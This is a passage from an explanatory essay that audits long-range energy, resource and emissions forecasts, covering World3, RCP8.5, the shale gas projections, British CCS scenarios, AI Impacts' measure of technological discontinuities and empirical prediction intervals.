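The claim probably spread because the book also contained a table of how long reserves of various minerals would last. If reserves equal *R* years of current consumption and consumption grows at a rate *g*, they last ln(1 + *gR*)/*g* years. For oil, the book gave 31 years at constant consumption. If consumption grew by 3.9% a year, this fell to 20 years, and five times the reserves raised it only to 50. The arithmetic is correct, and it shows why larger reserves add less time than one might expect. But the formula holds *R* fixed, although *R* depends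 on prices and technology. Companies kept finding more oil and learned to extract deposits that had been too expensive to count as reserves, and more than fifty years later the world is still producing oil.

### Would innovation have prevented collapse?

Critics made the same objection to World3. Cole and co-authors wrote in 1973 that the model collapses because its builders assumed a fixed stock of economically usable resources and diminishing returns in the technology for extracting them, and that "neither of these assumptions is historically valid". The economist Robert Solow added that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to find substitutes, and that pollution leads governments to regulate and tax it. According to Craig and colleagues, later analysis showed that World3 no longer tended towards collapse once modellers added innovation and substitution.

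Meadows and colleagues replied that several scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* already included technical progress well above historical rates, and that declines still followed unless people's values changed too. Their reply seems to contradict what Craig and colleagues report because the two sides represented progress differently. In 1973 Allen Kneese and a colleague at Resources for the Future told the US Congress that population, capital and pollution grow exponentially in the book's scenarios, while technology improves only in separate steps, if at all. A one-off improvement, however large, only delays when an exponentially growing quantity reaches a limit. If technology also improves exponentially and fast enough, *f* in the equation above need never reach 29%.

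The dispute is about whether innovation can keep pace, and World3 can't settle it because the modellers have to assume an answer. The critics can't simply assume the opposite, because Solow's argument requires prices to reflect damage, and Herrington cites research showing that they often don't. Fossil fuel subsidies, counting untaxed damage, came to 6.4% of world economic output.

### What agreement with the data shows

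Several researchers have compared World3 with statistics. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared three of the 1972 scenarios with statistics in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found that business as usual fitted best. Herrington used a 2004 version of the model, with ten variables and all four scenarios in the table, and found that the business as usual 2 and comprehensive technology scenarios fitted best. Nebel and colleagues suggest that she and Turner may disagree because they used different versions of the model.

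Herrington compared each scenario's latest value with the data, allowing an error of 20%, and its recent rate of change, allowing 50%. She also allowed a typical error of 20% over the period since about 1990. These limits are reasonable for global statistics but wide compared with the differences between the scenarios. Even the stabilised world, which fitted worst, was often not far from the data, and Herrington notes that the scenarios diverge much more after 2020.

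A match with the statistics is weak evidence for one scenario over another when their forecasts differ by much less than the typical error. Suppose one scenario gives 100 for some variable today, another gives 97, and a typical error is 20. An observed value of exactly 100 would favour the first scenario by a factor of e^(½(3/20)²), or 1.01. Ten independent variables like this one, all matching the first scenario exactly, would favour it by a factor of only 1.12. If the scenarios gave 100 and 60, a single exact match would favour the first by a factor of 7.4.

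Agreement up to 2020 is therefore very weak evidence about what comes after the turning points. For example, one of Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios ends in collapse and the other doesn't. She also compared the scenarios only with one another, and a trend forecast without limits might have fitted just as well.

In the business-as-usual run that the modellers documented in 1974, world population reaches six billion in 2000, which was almost exactly right, and peaks at seven billion in 2030. The actual population passed eight billion in 2022 and was still growing, so the projected peak was wrong, although a higher and later one could still come. Even the earlier agreement was partly luck. Turner found that birth and death rates had both been lower than in the run and that the two errors cancelled out.

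Nebel and colleagues tried to improve the model by adjusting 35 of its parameters. They started with values between 50% and 150% of the defaults and had a computer search repeatedly for the values that best matched the last fifty years of data. The overall error fell by 18% compared with business as usual. Most peaks were higher and came a few years later, but collapse still followed within about a decade.

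| Variable | Error in business as usual | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The fit became worse for food, resources and welfare. For food, Nebel and colleagues compared yearly rates of change and divided the typical error by the average rate. A no-change forecast would have an error of at least 1 by this measure, so World3 is not clearly better than assuming that food per person stays constant.

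Their recalibration also can't resolve the criticism from Cole and co-authors, because it finds better values for the causes already in a model but can't add a missing one. It is no surprise that a model whose structure produces collapse still produces it after tuning.

Part of the book's argument still holds. Jørgen Randers, a co-author, concluded in 2000 that resources were more plentiful than the team had assumed, and that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would end growth rather than resource shortages. Whether or not he is right about growth, pollution from burning fossil fuels has become a serious problem well before the fuels run out.

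### The Kaya identity

Analysts who want to know which part of an emissions forecast went wrong usually start with the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese engineer Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP/population) × (energy/GDP) × (CO₂/energy).

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the economy's total output. The last two factors are called energy intensity and carbon intensity. The equation is true by definition, since everything on the right cancels except CO₂. Because the factors multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add up, and so do the errors in forecasting those rates. If a forecaster overestimates growth in income per head by 1 percentage point a year and gets the other factors right, her forecast of emissions growth is also 1 point too high.

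An identity can show which factors contain errors but not what caused them. GDP appears in two of the factors here, income (GDP per person) and energy intensity (energy use per unit of GDP). Suppose a forecaster overestimates GDP growth by 1 percentage point but is exactly right about energy use. The analyst will find an error of +1 point in income growth and −1 point in energy intensity growth, even though the energy forecast was correct.

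Emissions between 2005 and 2017 grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines from the IPCC's fifth assessment and 73% of its baselines built on the newer Shared Socio-economic Pathways. Burgess and colleagues used the Kaya identity to explain why. The main reason in both sets was that the baselines overestimated income per head. Their figures for worldwide energy intensity were about right, so they did not offset the income error. Their figures for carbon intensity were slightly too high in most regions.

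### What the income forecasts left out

The financial crisis of 2008–2009 explains nearly all of the income error in the rich countries. Leaving out those two years made little difference to the error in developing regions, where growth fell short of the forecasts by about 1 to 3 percentage points a year. Burgess and colleagues connect this shortfall with events such as the Arab Spring and Venezuela's inflation crisis.

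Modellers could have allowed for events of this kind, even though nobody could have been expected to foresee each one. Recessions tend to be larger than booms, so a forecast that assumes normal growth every year will be too high on average. For example, if an economy grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 2% in the tenth, average growth is 2.5%. A forecast of 3% a year is then about 22% too high after forty years.

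The baselines leave out the economic damage from climate change, which makes the highest ones hard to believe as full descriptions of the future. In SSP5-8.5, the newer counterpart of RCP8.5, today's developing regions are far richer in 2100 than rich countries are now, yet other researchers project that this much warming would make many of those regions uninhabitable. Estimates of the damage vary widely, and one well-known model estimates it at only 8.5% of GDP for 6 °C of warming. If the damage is large, it would also lower emissions, so baselines that omit it would be too high.

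Income could still catch up with each baseline, and Burgess and colleagues calculated how fast it would have to grow after 2020 to do so. Catching up by 2040 means making up 15 years of error in 20 years, so each point of growth error adds 15/20, or 0.75 points, to the required rate. Catching up by 2100 adds only 15/80, or about 0.19 points. A region that fell short by 2 points a year and had a projected growth rate of 3% would need to grow 4.5% a year to catch up by 2040, but less than 3.4% a year to catch up by 2100. Burgess and colleagues judged that catching up by 2040 was unlikely in general but that catching up by 2100 was possible.

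### When emissions ran high

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared emissions from 1990 to 2017 with four generations of scenarios, beginning with the IPCC's first assessment, and found that the scenarios did not systematically overestimate or underestimate global emissions. Emissions mostly stayed near the middle of the ranges, although after 2000 they exceeded the whole range of the first set, which contained no high scenario.

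Where emissions fell within the range of scenarios depended strongly on the date, so a critic could have called the same scenarios too optimistic in 2010 and alarmist in 2017. Emissions grew slowly from 1992 to 1998. From 1999 to 2012 they grew fast enough to run close to the high scenarios, and researchers began to argue that the top of the range was too low. Growth then fell below 1% a year from 2013 to 2016, and emissions returned to the middle of the range.

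The main change in the 2000s was in energy use. Researchers at the time pointed to unexpected economic growth in Asia and Eastern Europe, and to energy intensity, which had stopped falling. The older scenarios underestimated emissions growth outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and most overestimated it inside the OECD.

These regional errors offset each other in the global total. The movement of factories from rich countries to poorer ones may have contributed to them, since the modellers explicitly included trade only in energy. When a steelworks moves from Germany to China, German emissions fall and Chinese emissions rise, but the world total may hardly change. Pedersen and colleagues could not establish how much this contributed. They warn that one can be "right for the wrong reasons", and that good agreement so far is little proof of good performance later. Their results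 and conclusions also give opposite directions for the regional income errors, so they don't settle the question.

Burgess and Pedersen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Burgess and colleagues measure what share of the recent baselines were too high from 2005 onward. Pedersen and colleagues test whether emissions stayed within the scenarios' range over a longer period, which includes the fast growth that the earlier sets underestimated. Both find that recent emissions were near the low end of the newest baselines. Both teams also have a stake in the debate. Two of Pedersen's co-authors helped to produce scenario sets that the study tests, and two of Burgess's had already criticised the high scenarios. The evidence favours Burgess and colleagues on whether the newest baselines started too high, but Pedersen and colleagues are right that the IPCC's scenarios have not always been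 too high.

### What happened to RCP8.5

Of the four Representative Concentration Pathways, RCP8.5 was the closest to the median of the fifth assessment's baselines, which gave researchers some basis for treating it as typical. But the median reflects only agreement among the modelling groups, many of which shared assumptions that now look wrong.

The most important omission concerned coal. In RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, coal use per person multiplies by the end of the century, whereas the IEA's 2019 outlook projected that it would fall even under current policies. Burgess and colleagues found that the high baselines greatly overestimated the cost of solar power relative to coal. Most baselines, high or not, also showed no fall in carbon intensity without climate policy. The modellers had in effect assumed that only climate policy would make the energy supply cleaner, so when they left out the policy,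 they also left out improvements in technology. Cheaper solar power and other changes then lowered carbon intensity for reasons that went beyond climate policy.

Burgess and colleagues concluded in 2020 that climate researchers should stop using RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 as reference scenarios. The climate modellers who designed the main scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment have since set their highest pathway below SSP5-8.5, because they judged that such high emissions had become implausible. They based this judgement partly on climate policy, which the older baselines excluded by design, so the change does not prove that RCP8.5 was implausible when it was created. It is also not evidence of how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide.

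### When the forecast changes the outcome

Modellers also tend to leave out the forecast's own effect on the outcome. Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen (2021), in *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball*, argue that energy scenarios do more to shape the future than to foresee it, because governments, firms and campaigners coordinate their plans around them. A scenario has to be credible to have this effect, but it need not be accurate. The paper cites research on the German anti-nuclear movement, whose scenarios were influential partly because they used the government's own growth forecasts.

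Publishing a figure is not enough to make it come true. A month after the 1973 embargo, President Nixon announced a plan with a graph showing American oil imports falling to zero by 1980. Craig and colleagues write that the graph had little or no analysis behind it. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

A warning has the opposite aim, and this puts the forecaster in an awkward position. Suppose that some harm will reach 100 if nobody acts, and that people respond to any forecast *F* above 60 by reducing the harm by half of the excess. The outcome is then

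*A* = 100 − 0.5(*F* − 60).

If the forecaster publishes 100, the outcome is 80 and she looks alarmist. To be accurate, she has to publish a figure that is still right after people react to it. Setting the forecast equal to the outcome (*F* = *A*) gives about 87. That forecast is perfectly accurate, but it leads to more harm than publishing 100 would have. The honest solution is to publish both figures and say which one assumes that nobody acts.

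The warning about the ozone layer is the standard example of one that helped to prevent its own outcome. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica each spring. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol and later tightened the limits until production had nearly ended. The much greater ozone losses that growing emissions would have caused did not occur.

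Conditional scoring checks a forecast by rerunning the original model with the emissions that actually occurred. An auditor who instead compared the forecast losses with today's ozone layer would wrongly call the warning a false alarm. In an invented example, chemists forecast that ozone will fall by 10% by a certain year if CFC emissions keep growing. Governments then cut emissions, and ozone falls by 4%. The original model, rerun with the actual emissions, gives a fall of 3%.

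| Comparison | Log error |
|---|---|
| Original forecast against outcome (10% and 4%) | +0.92 |
| Due to emissions (10% and 3%) | +1.20 |
| Due to the chemistry (3% and 4%) | −0.29 |

The forecast was far too high, but the model slightly underestimated the damage from a given amount of CFCs. The auditor should report both results. The difference between 10% and 3% is an estimate of the loss avoided. It should not count as a successful prediction, because nobody can observe the world in which that loss would have happened.

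The treaty is also no excuse for errors made before it. The early models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in very cold polar air, so the chemists did not foresee the Antarctic ozone hole. This ordinary omission made their warning too mild.

Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim that people listened, so an auditor should ask for evidence. It should show that someone took a specific action before the outcome departed from the forecast, and that the action was large enough to explain the gap. Records should also show that the warning influenced the decision. The ozone case passes these tests. The high forecasts of American energy use in 2000 mostly fail them, because the embargo and the price rises did far more than the forecasts to change how people used energy. *The Limits to Growth* may have encouraged environmental policy, but that doesn't explain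 why the world had more oil than the book assumed.

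## Missed breaks, expected breaks that never came, and ranges that were too narrow

A cause that a model leaves out can act slowly, as better refrigerators did in the United States, or change an outcome within a few years. Forecasters have missed sudden changes and have also predicted some that didn't happen. Nearly all of them missed the break in American energy use in 1973, and the US government's forecasters missed the shale gas boom after 2008. British modellers expected coal power stations that capture their carbon dioxide to be common by 2022, but Britain still had none. Because so many forecasters made the same mistake at the same time, the range of their forecasts was also a poor guide to what could happen.

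### Measuring a jump

Anyone who wants to count breaks needs a rule for what counts as one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, wrote such a rule for its search through the history of technology. In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group expresses each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value)/(past progress per year) − years since the last value.

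Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the jump is 95 years. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the quantity.

The researchers call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They call a jump robust if they judge that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of roughly 7,000 years.

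This measure depends heavily on how fast the earlier trend was. A ten-year jump is a sudden rise of 22% for a quantity that grows by 2% a year, but a sudden increase by a factor of about 1,000 for one that doubles every year. A fast-moving field will therefore show few jumps, even if some of its advances are large enough to surprise everyone working in it.

A jump in level also differs from a change in growth rate, and the difference matters most for long-range forecasts. If a quantity suddenly rises by 20% and then grows at its old rate, a forecaster who missed the jump is 17% too low the next year and still 17% too low twenty years later. If the annual growth rate instead rises permanently by 3 percentage points, a forecaster who missed the change is only 3% too low after one year but 45% too low after twenty.

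Some inventions cause both a sudden jump and faster progress afterward. In 1987 physicists found a material that superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The printing press mainly changed the growth rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the number of books produced in Western Europe, but the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

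### How common large jumps are

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, gives these counts:

| Type of jump | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years and robust | 12 | 32% |

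Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

These shares are too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain a break. They started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, many from members of the public. AI Impacts therefore calls the result a loose upper bound. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies a chance of about 3% over a thirty-year forecast. The modern rate could be higher, because this average includes centuries with few records and most of the jumps came after 1800.

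The counts also depend on which curve the researchers fit. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to about 400 years of growth on an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that trend the jump is 11 or 13 years.

Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Until 1919 ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes were improving every year, but they could not set a record for the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. A forecaster could have foreseen this jump by tracking the speed and range of aircraft separately, but not by extending the record for Atlantic crossings. Grace makes the same point about ballistic missiles, which have to be extremely fast to reach another continent.

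Two of the 38 trends concern AI: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and errors in an annual image-recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a jump of ten years or more. This is weak evidence that AI advances smoothly, because it rests on only two trends, and the image trend had only two years of data before AlexNet.

The definition also leaves out several kinds of break. It covers only faster progress, so it excludes slowdowns, such as when chip clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s. If a technology stagnates for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the definition counts the jump as zero. The researchers also can't score a new technology's first two data points, because there is no trend to compare them with.

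A change in growth rate doesn't count as a jump, but Grace noticed sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the connection is real, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

### The oil embargo

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, which slowed the growth of American energy use. AI Impacts' rule would not count this break because it counts only increases in growth, but for anyone forecasting the year 2000, the break was the most important event of the period.

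The embargo lasted only a few months, and its direct effect on energy use in 2000 would have been small. If it had cut energy use once by 5% and growth had then returned to the 3.6% a year that Dupree and West assumed, their forecast would have been about 5% too high. Their forecast was almost twice the outcome because the shift towards efficiency lasted for decades, which the forecasts of 1975 and 1979 also missed.

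Craig and colleagues conclude that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 underestimated the importance of surprises that their models did not include. One such surprise could make dozens of forecasts of energy use in 2000 too high at once, because they all predicted the same quantity. The forecasts collected by the Department of Energy covered an enormous range, yet actual use was at the very bottom of it. A reader in the late 1970s could reasonably have thought that such a wide range covered most of what might happen.

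### What Shell foresaw

Shell's planners are famous for anticipating the oil crisis, and they partly deserve that reputation. They had studied the market from the exporters' side and concluded that some countries had little reason to keep raising output, since they already earned more than they could usefully spend. Before the crisis, the planners warned Shell's managers to expect a sharp rise in prices by the mid-1970s.

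Shell's planners did not foresee the war of October 1973 or the embargo that followed. Wack compared their forecast to seeing rain on the upper Ganges and knowing that a flood would come, but not on which day. The forecast was still valuable to a company deciding whether to build refineries. In one of the six scenarios from January 1973, the governments of oil-consuming countries also limited consumption, and in 1974 the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel.

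But Shell's planners gave no probabilities, so nobody can say how much credit they deserve for a scenario that turned out to be partly right. With six scenarios, it would have been surprising if none had resembled what happened. Much of the story comes from people who worked at Shell. The crisis came within a year of the scenarios, so anticipating it shows that the planners understood the oil market of the early 1970s, but not that they could have foreseen how efficient America would be in 2000.

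### Shale gas

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, publishes projections every year and regularly compares old ones with the outcomes. Natural gas production is one of its clearest misses. An earlier EIA review, with data up to 2013, gives the errors of successive editions. These are the errors for that year:

| Edition | Lead time | Projected production compared with actual |
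|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 8 years | −13.2% |
| 2006 | 7 years | −19.3% |
| 2008 | 5 years | −20.1% |
| 2010 | 3 years | −22.2% |
| 2011 | 2 years | −10.5% |
| 2012 | 1 year | −6.3% |

The 2010 edition was further off for 2013 than the 2005 edition had been, although forecasts normally improve as the date approaches. Its starting point was accurate, with an error of −0.1% for 2009, but its growth rate was too low by about 6 percentage points a year. The boom had already begun by then, and the modellers, like the energy forecasters of 1975, knew about the break but underestimated what would follow.

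The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) traces the error to productivity. From about 2008, companies drilled longer horizontal wells through shale and got better at cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid, so each well produced more gas than the EIA had assumed. In some years, gas production exceeded even the EIA's high-supply case, in which technology improves faster.

One missed break caused errors in several other forecasts. More gas lowered gas prices, which led power companies to burn less coal, so coal use fell faster than the EIA had projected. The country also needed fewer imports and eventually became a net exporter of gas. EIA tables show huge percentage errors for net imports as they approached zero. Once net imports turn negative, the log error is undefined, and an auditor has to report the error in cubic feet.

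The EIA usually explains its misses by saying that its main projection assumes current laws will not change. This is a fair defence of its low wind and solar projections, because Congress repeatedly extended tax credits that the modellers had to treat as expiring. It does little to excuse the gas projections, because new drilling methods did not need a new law.

### Carbon capture and hydrogen in Britain

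Forecasters can also expect a break that doesn't happen. In *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*, Gharde, Larkin and colleagues (2025) compared what had happened by 2022 with more than 80 scenarios of British energy use from 2002 to 2009 and with the earlier scenarios of their own institute, the Tyndall Centre.

Most of the scenarios had carbon capture and storage (CCS) working at scale by 2022, mostly on coal plants. CCS separates carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust and stores it underground. Coal supplied about a third of Britain's electricity in 2002, and every scenario still had coal plants in 2022, with or without CCS. Some coal plants were in fact still running in 2022, so a scenario with a little coal that year was correct, but the modellers were wrong to expect a lot of coal power with CCS. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024 without having fitted CCS to any of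 them at scale.

Hydrogen was another disappointment, although fewer modellers had relied on it. About 40% of the scenarios from outside the Tyndall Centre included hydrogen for heating, transport or electricity. In the Tyndall Centre's early scenarios, hydrogen met about 20% of energy demand, except in one where it failed. Today industry uses some hydrogen as a raw material, but hardly anyone in Britain uses it as a fuel.

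The expectation about CCS was understandable, because every component already worked commercially in the early 2000s. But building CCS at scale also required someone to combine the components in a full-size plant, someone to provide pipelines and storage, and a government willing to pay for years. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of all three was about 34%. A modeller who considers each step likely can easily make the mistake of assuming that all three together are likely.

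Many of the scenarios also had to meet a limit on emissions. A modeller who expects coal to stay cheap needs CCS to meet that limit. A scenario may therefore include CCS more because of the target than because anyone believed it would be ready in time. This partly excuses the error, as with normative scenarios in general, but it doesn't help a government that plans its power supply around the result.

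Renewable power, by contrast, grew more than tenfold between 2002 and 2022, more than most scenarios had allowed. Gharde and colleagues conclude that modellers tend to overestimate unproven technologies, while mature ones can outpace them. The British record supports this for CCS and renewables, but the conclusion is less secure as a general rule, because nuclear power was also mature and has fallen short of the IEA's normative scenarios worldwide.

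### The scenario that got demand right

British final energy demand (the energy delivered to users) fell from 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. Gharde writes in *The promise and the proof* (2025) that demand this low was considered plausible in only one of 80 scenarios. That scenario, the Tyndall Centre's "Red", was close to the actual level.

That goes further than the evidence. The comparison of demand covers only the scenarios with usable data, not all 80. The researchers also had to estimate most of the 2022 figures by drawing a straight line from each scenario's starting year to 2050. A straight line from 147 million tonnes in 2002 passes through 116 million in 2022 only if demand falls to about 73 million, half the original level, by 2050. A modeller who expected a quick fall followed by a plateau would fail this test even with the right figure for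 2022. Modellers can also leave a possibility out of a scenario while still considering it plausible.

Still, the main finding is probably right, because many scenarios showed demand falling but hardly any showed it falling as far as it did. Better efficiency in homes, industry and services was a major cause. Gharde and colleagues also mention weak economic growth, the move of some manufacturing abroad and the pandemic, so not all of the fall came from efficiency gains that bolder modellers should have imagined.

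The Red scenario, like Lovins's soft energy path, forecast total demand well but the mix of fuels poorly. In all of the Tyndall Centre's scenarios, electricity supplied at least 55% of household energy by 2022. The actual share was 24%, barely above the 22% of 2002.

The auditors blame much of the error on models that minimise the cost of the energy system, and point out that the Red scenario was instead built by starting from a future that met the emissions target and working backwards. But Red was one of the auditors' own scenarios, and its one success is weak evidence for the method, since the other Tyndall scenarios used a similar approach and missed. Some of the cost-minimising models did better on hydrogen, which they left out almost entirely because it was expensive.

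### Why scenarios follow the debates of their day

The modellers of 2002–2009 had precedents for projecting falling energy demand. In 1979 the International Institute for Environment and Development responded to a government paper that had forecast high demand. It published scenarios in which Britain's economy grew for fifty years while the country used less energy than it did at the time. The institute built these scenarios up from more than 400 categories of energy use.

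*Energy scenario choices*, by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, examines twelve British scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002. It found that scenario developers chose what to vary according to the debates of their time, which limited what anyone could learn from the results.

The government's 1978 paper came out of the first oil crisis. It contained only one forecast, but the government said it covered "a wide range of possible futures". After critics objected, the government published two cases the next year, with economic growth of 2% and 3%. In 1982 a group at the University of Birmingham took its high demand figures from the government and its low ones from the institute, so its range was just the gap between two sides of an existing argument. The group also ran its model with and without nuclear power, possibly because of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

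A 1994 study for the government produced 18 scenarios by combining three assumptions about the return that investors require with six combinations of fuel prices, environmental policy and nuclear power. All 18 came from the same model, so they could not show what would happen if the model was wrong.

Modellers can't vary everything, because there are infinitely many possible scenarios and people can compare only a handful at once. Public debate is a poor guide to which uncertainties will matter in twenty years, since people rarely argue about changes they haven't thought of. Still, it is natural to choose the uncertainties that readers already argue about, and a government minister would be annoyed by a report that ignored them. Trutnevyte and colleagues recommend that several organisations develop scenarios with different methods, and that modellers think more about changes in how a country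 governs its energy system. Drawing on ten experts it brought together in February 2026, the Tyndall Centre also called for more varied methods and for commissioning a broader set of people.

### Why agreement makes a range too narrow

People often treat the spread of a set of scenarios as a measure of uncertainty. This fails when the authors share assumptions. Let the log error of forecaster *i* be

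*e*ᵢ = *b* + *d*ᵢ,

where *b* is an error that all the forecasters share, such as faith in CCS, and *d*ᵢ is an error that only forecaster *i* makes. Differences between forecasts depend only on *d*ᵢ, because *b* cancels when one subtracts one forecast from another. The spread therefore contains no information about the shared error.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for the shared error and 0.1 for the individual errors. A reader averages twenty forecasts and uses their spread to put a 90% range around the average, about 16% either way. Averaging removes almost all of the individual error but none of the shared error, so the range will contain the outcome only about 59% of the time. Collecting a hundred forecasts wouldn't help, because it would only measure the spread more precisely.

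The same problem affects a single forecaster who publishes a high, a middle and a low case from one model. The EIA was right to vary the pace of drilling technology in its high-supply case for gas, but it varied it by too little. Experts who state their own ranges also tend to make them too narrow, as Meng and colleagues found for the costs of energy technologies.

### Building a range from past errors

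An alternative is to ignore forecasters' stated uncertainty and base the range on their past errors, which include shared mistakes as well as individual ones. Statisticians call this range an empirical prediction interval, and weather forecasters use the same idea to draw the cone that shows where a hurricane may go. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested the method on 18 quantities from the EIA's annual outlook, including electricity sales and the price of natural gas.

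The method starts with a table of every past forecast and its outcome, which the analyst sorts by lead time. Kaack and colleagues used percentage errors for most quantities and log errors for prices. Suppose an agency's last nine forecasts at a lead time of five years had these log errors:

−0.08, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.13, 0.20.

The median is 0.05, so the agency has tended to forecast slightly too high. Its new forecast for five years from now is 100. Each past error *e* corresponds to a possible outcome of 100 × exp(−*e*), by the definition of the log error. The largest error, 0.20, gives 82, and the smallest, −0.08, gives 108. If the next error comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ordering, so it has an 80% chance of falling between the smallest and the largest, which makes 82 to 108 an 80% range.

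This range assumes that the agency will keep forecasting too high. To remove that assumption, the analyst subtracts the median error from each error. The centred errors run from −0.13 to 0.15, and the range becomes 86 to 114. A third option is to keep only the standard deviation of the errors, about 0.083, and draw a normal distribution around the new forecast. Its 80% range is 90 to 111. Kaack and colleagues tried all three options. They also tried a normal distribution based on how much the quantity had varied in the past, which is useful when few old forecasts exist.

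Where there are no old forecasts, an analyst can sometimes produce them by applying a forecasting rule to only the data available at the time. Lee and Scholtes (2014) describe how to use these hindcasts in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, and Farmer and Lafond used them for technology costs. The rule must be mechanical, because experts can't forget what happened afterwards.

### The test on later years

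Any method can fit the errors from which an analyst built it. Kaack and colleagues therefore used the record from 1985 to 2002 to build their ranges and tested them on the editions of 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009. They judged the results with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (*P*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *A*])² d*x*.

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gave that the outcome would be at most *x*, and the second term is 1 if *x* is at least as large as the actual outcome *A*, and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and for a single number the score is just the size of the error. The score punishes ranges that are too narrow and ranges that are too wide. Suppose a forecast misses by 0.2 on the log scale:

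| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| A single number | 0.20 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 1 | 0.25 |

The normal distribution based on past errors did significantly better than the EIA's published scenarios for all 18 quantities. For gas prices and electricity sales, the scenarios were only marginally better than the main projection with no range. This comparison is a little unfair to the EIA, which doesn't claim that its scenarios represent probabilities. But many readers treat them as probabilities, and those readers would have been better off with a simple calculation from the EIA's past errors.

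The test also showed that correcting the EIA's projection for past bias, by shifting it by its median past error, made it worse for most quantities. Coal production and household energy use were exceptions. The EIA's 2005 edition, for example, put gas production 6.8% too high for 2005 and 13.2% too low for 2013. An analyst who lowered the later figures because of the first error would have made the second one larger. So past errors were a better guide to the size of future errors than to their direction.

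For 10 of the 18 quantities, a no-change forecast beat the EIA's main projection in the test years. Kaack and colleagues attribute this to changes in trend that happened to favour no-change forecasts, such as electricity sales levelling off, so the result may not hold for other periods.

### What past errors cannot contain

The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which is never quite true because models, markets and laws change. The records are also short. For a lead time of nine years, the period from 1985 to 2002 gives only about nine errors, and these overlap, so they are not independent.

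The results are still encouraging. Ranges based on older surprises were wide enough to beat the scenarios, even though the test years included the shale boom and the financial crisis, which were not in the record used to build the ranges. Kaack and colleagues suggested in a conference paper that their findings could apply to other fields with similarly limited data.

A range built from past errors accounts only for breaks as large as those that have already happened. Suppose thirty past errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. A normal distribution then gives a chance of less than one in a million that the next forecast will miss by more than 0.5, which is about the size of the worst misses on American energy use. Thirty data points are too few to support such a small probability. Kaack and colleagues warn that extreme errors are common in energy forecasting and that a normal distribution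 may understate them.

A forecaster can allow for this by adding a small chance of a break. If that chance is 3%, as AI Impacts' figures imply for thirty years, and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 when a break occurs, the original 95% range still contains the outcome about 93% of the time. But the chance of missing by more than 0.5 rises to about 1%. Someone who cares about the most likely outcomes can ignore the difference, but it matters for deciding how strong to build a dam or how much spare capacity a power grid needs.

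The 3% is only a placeholder. It is too high for an ordinary trend because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump. But its definition excludes slowdowns and changes in growth rate, which caused most of the error in the forecasts of American energy use and shale gas.

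## Forecasts of computing power and the electricity it uses

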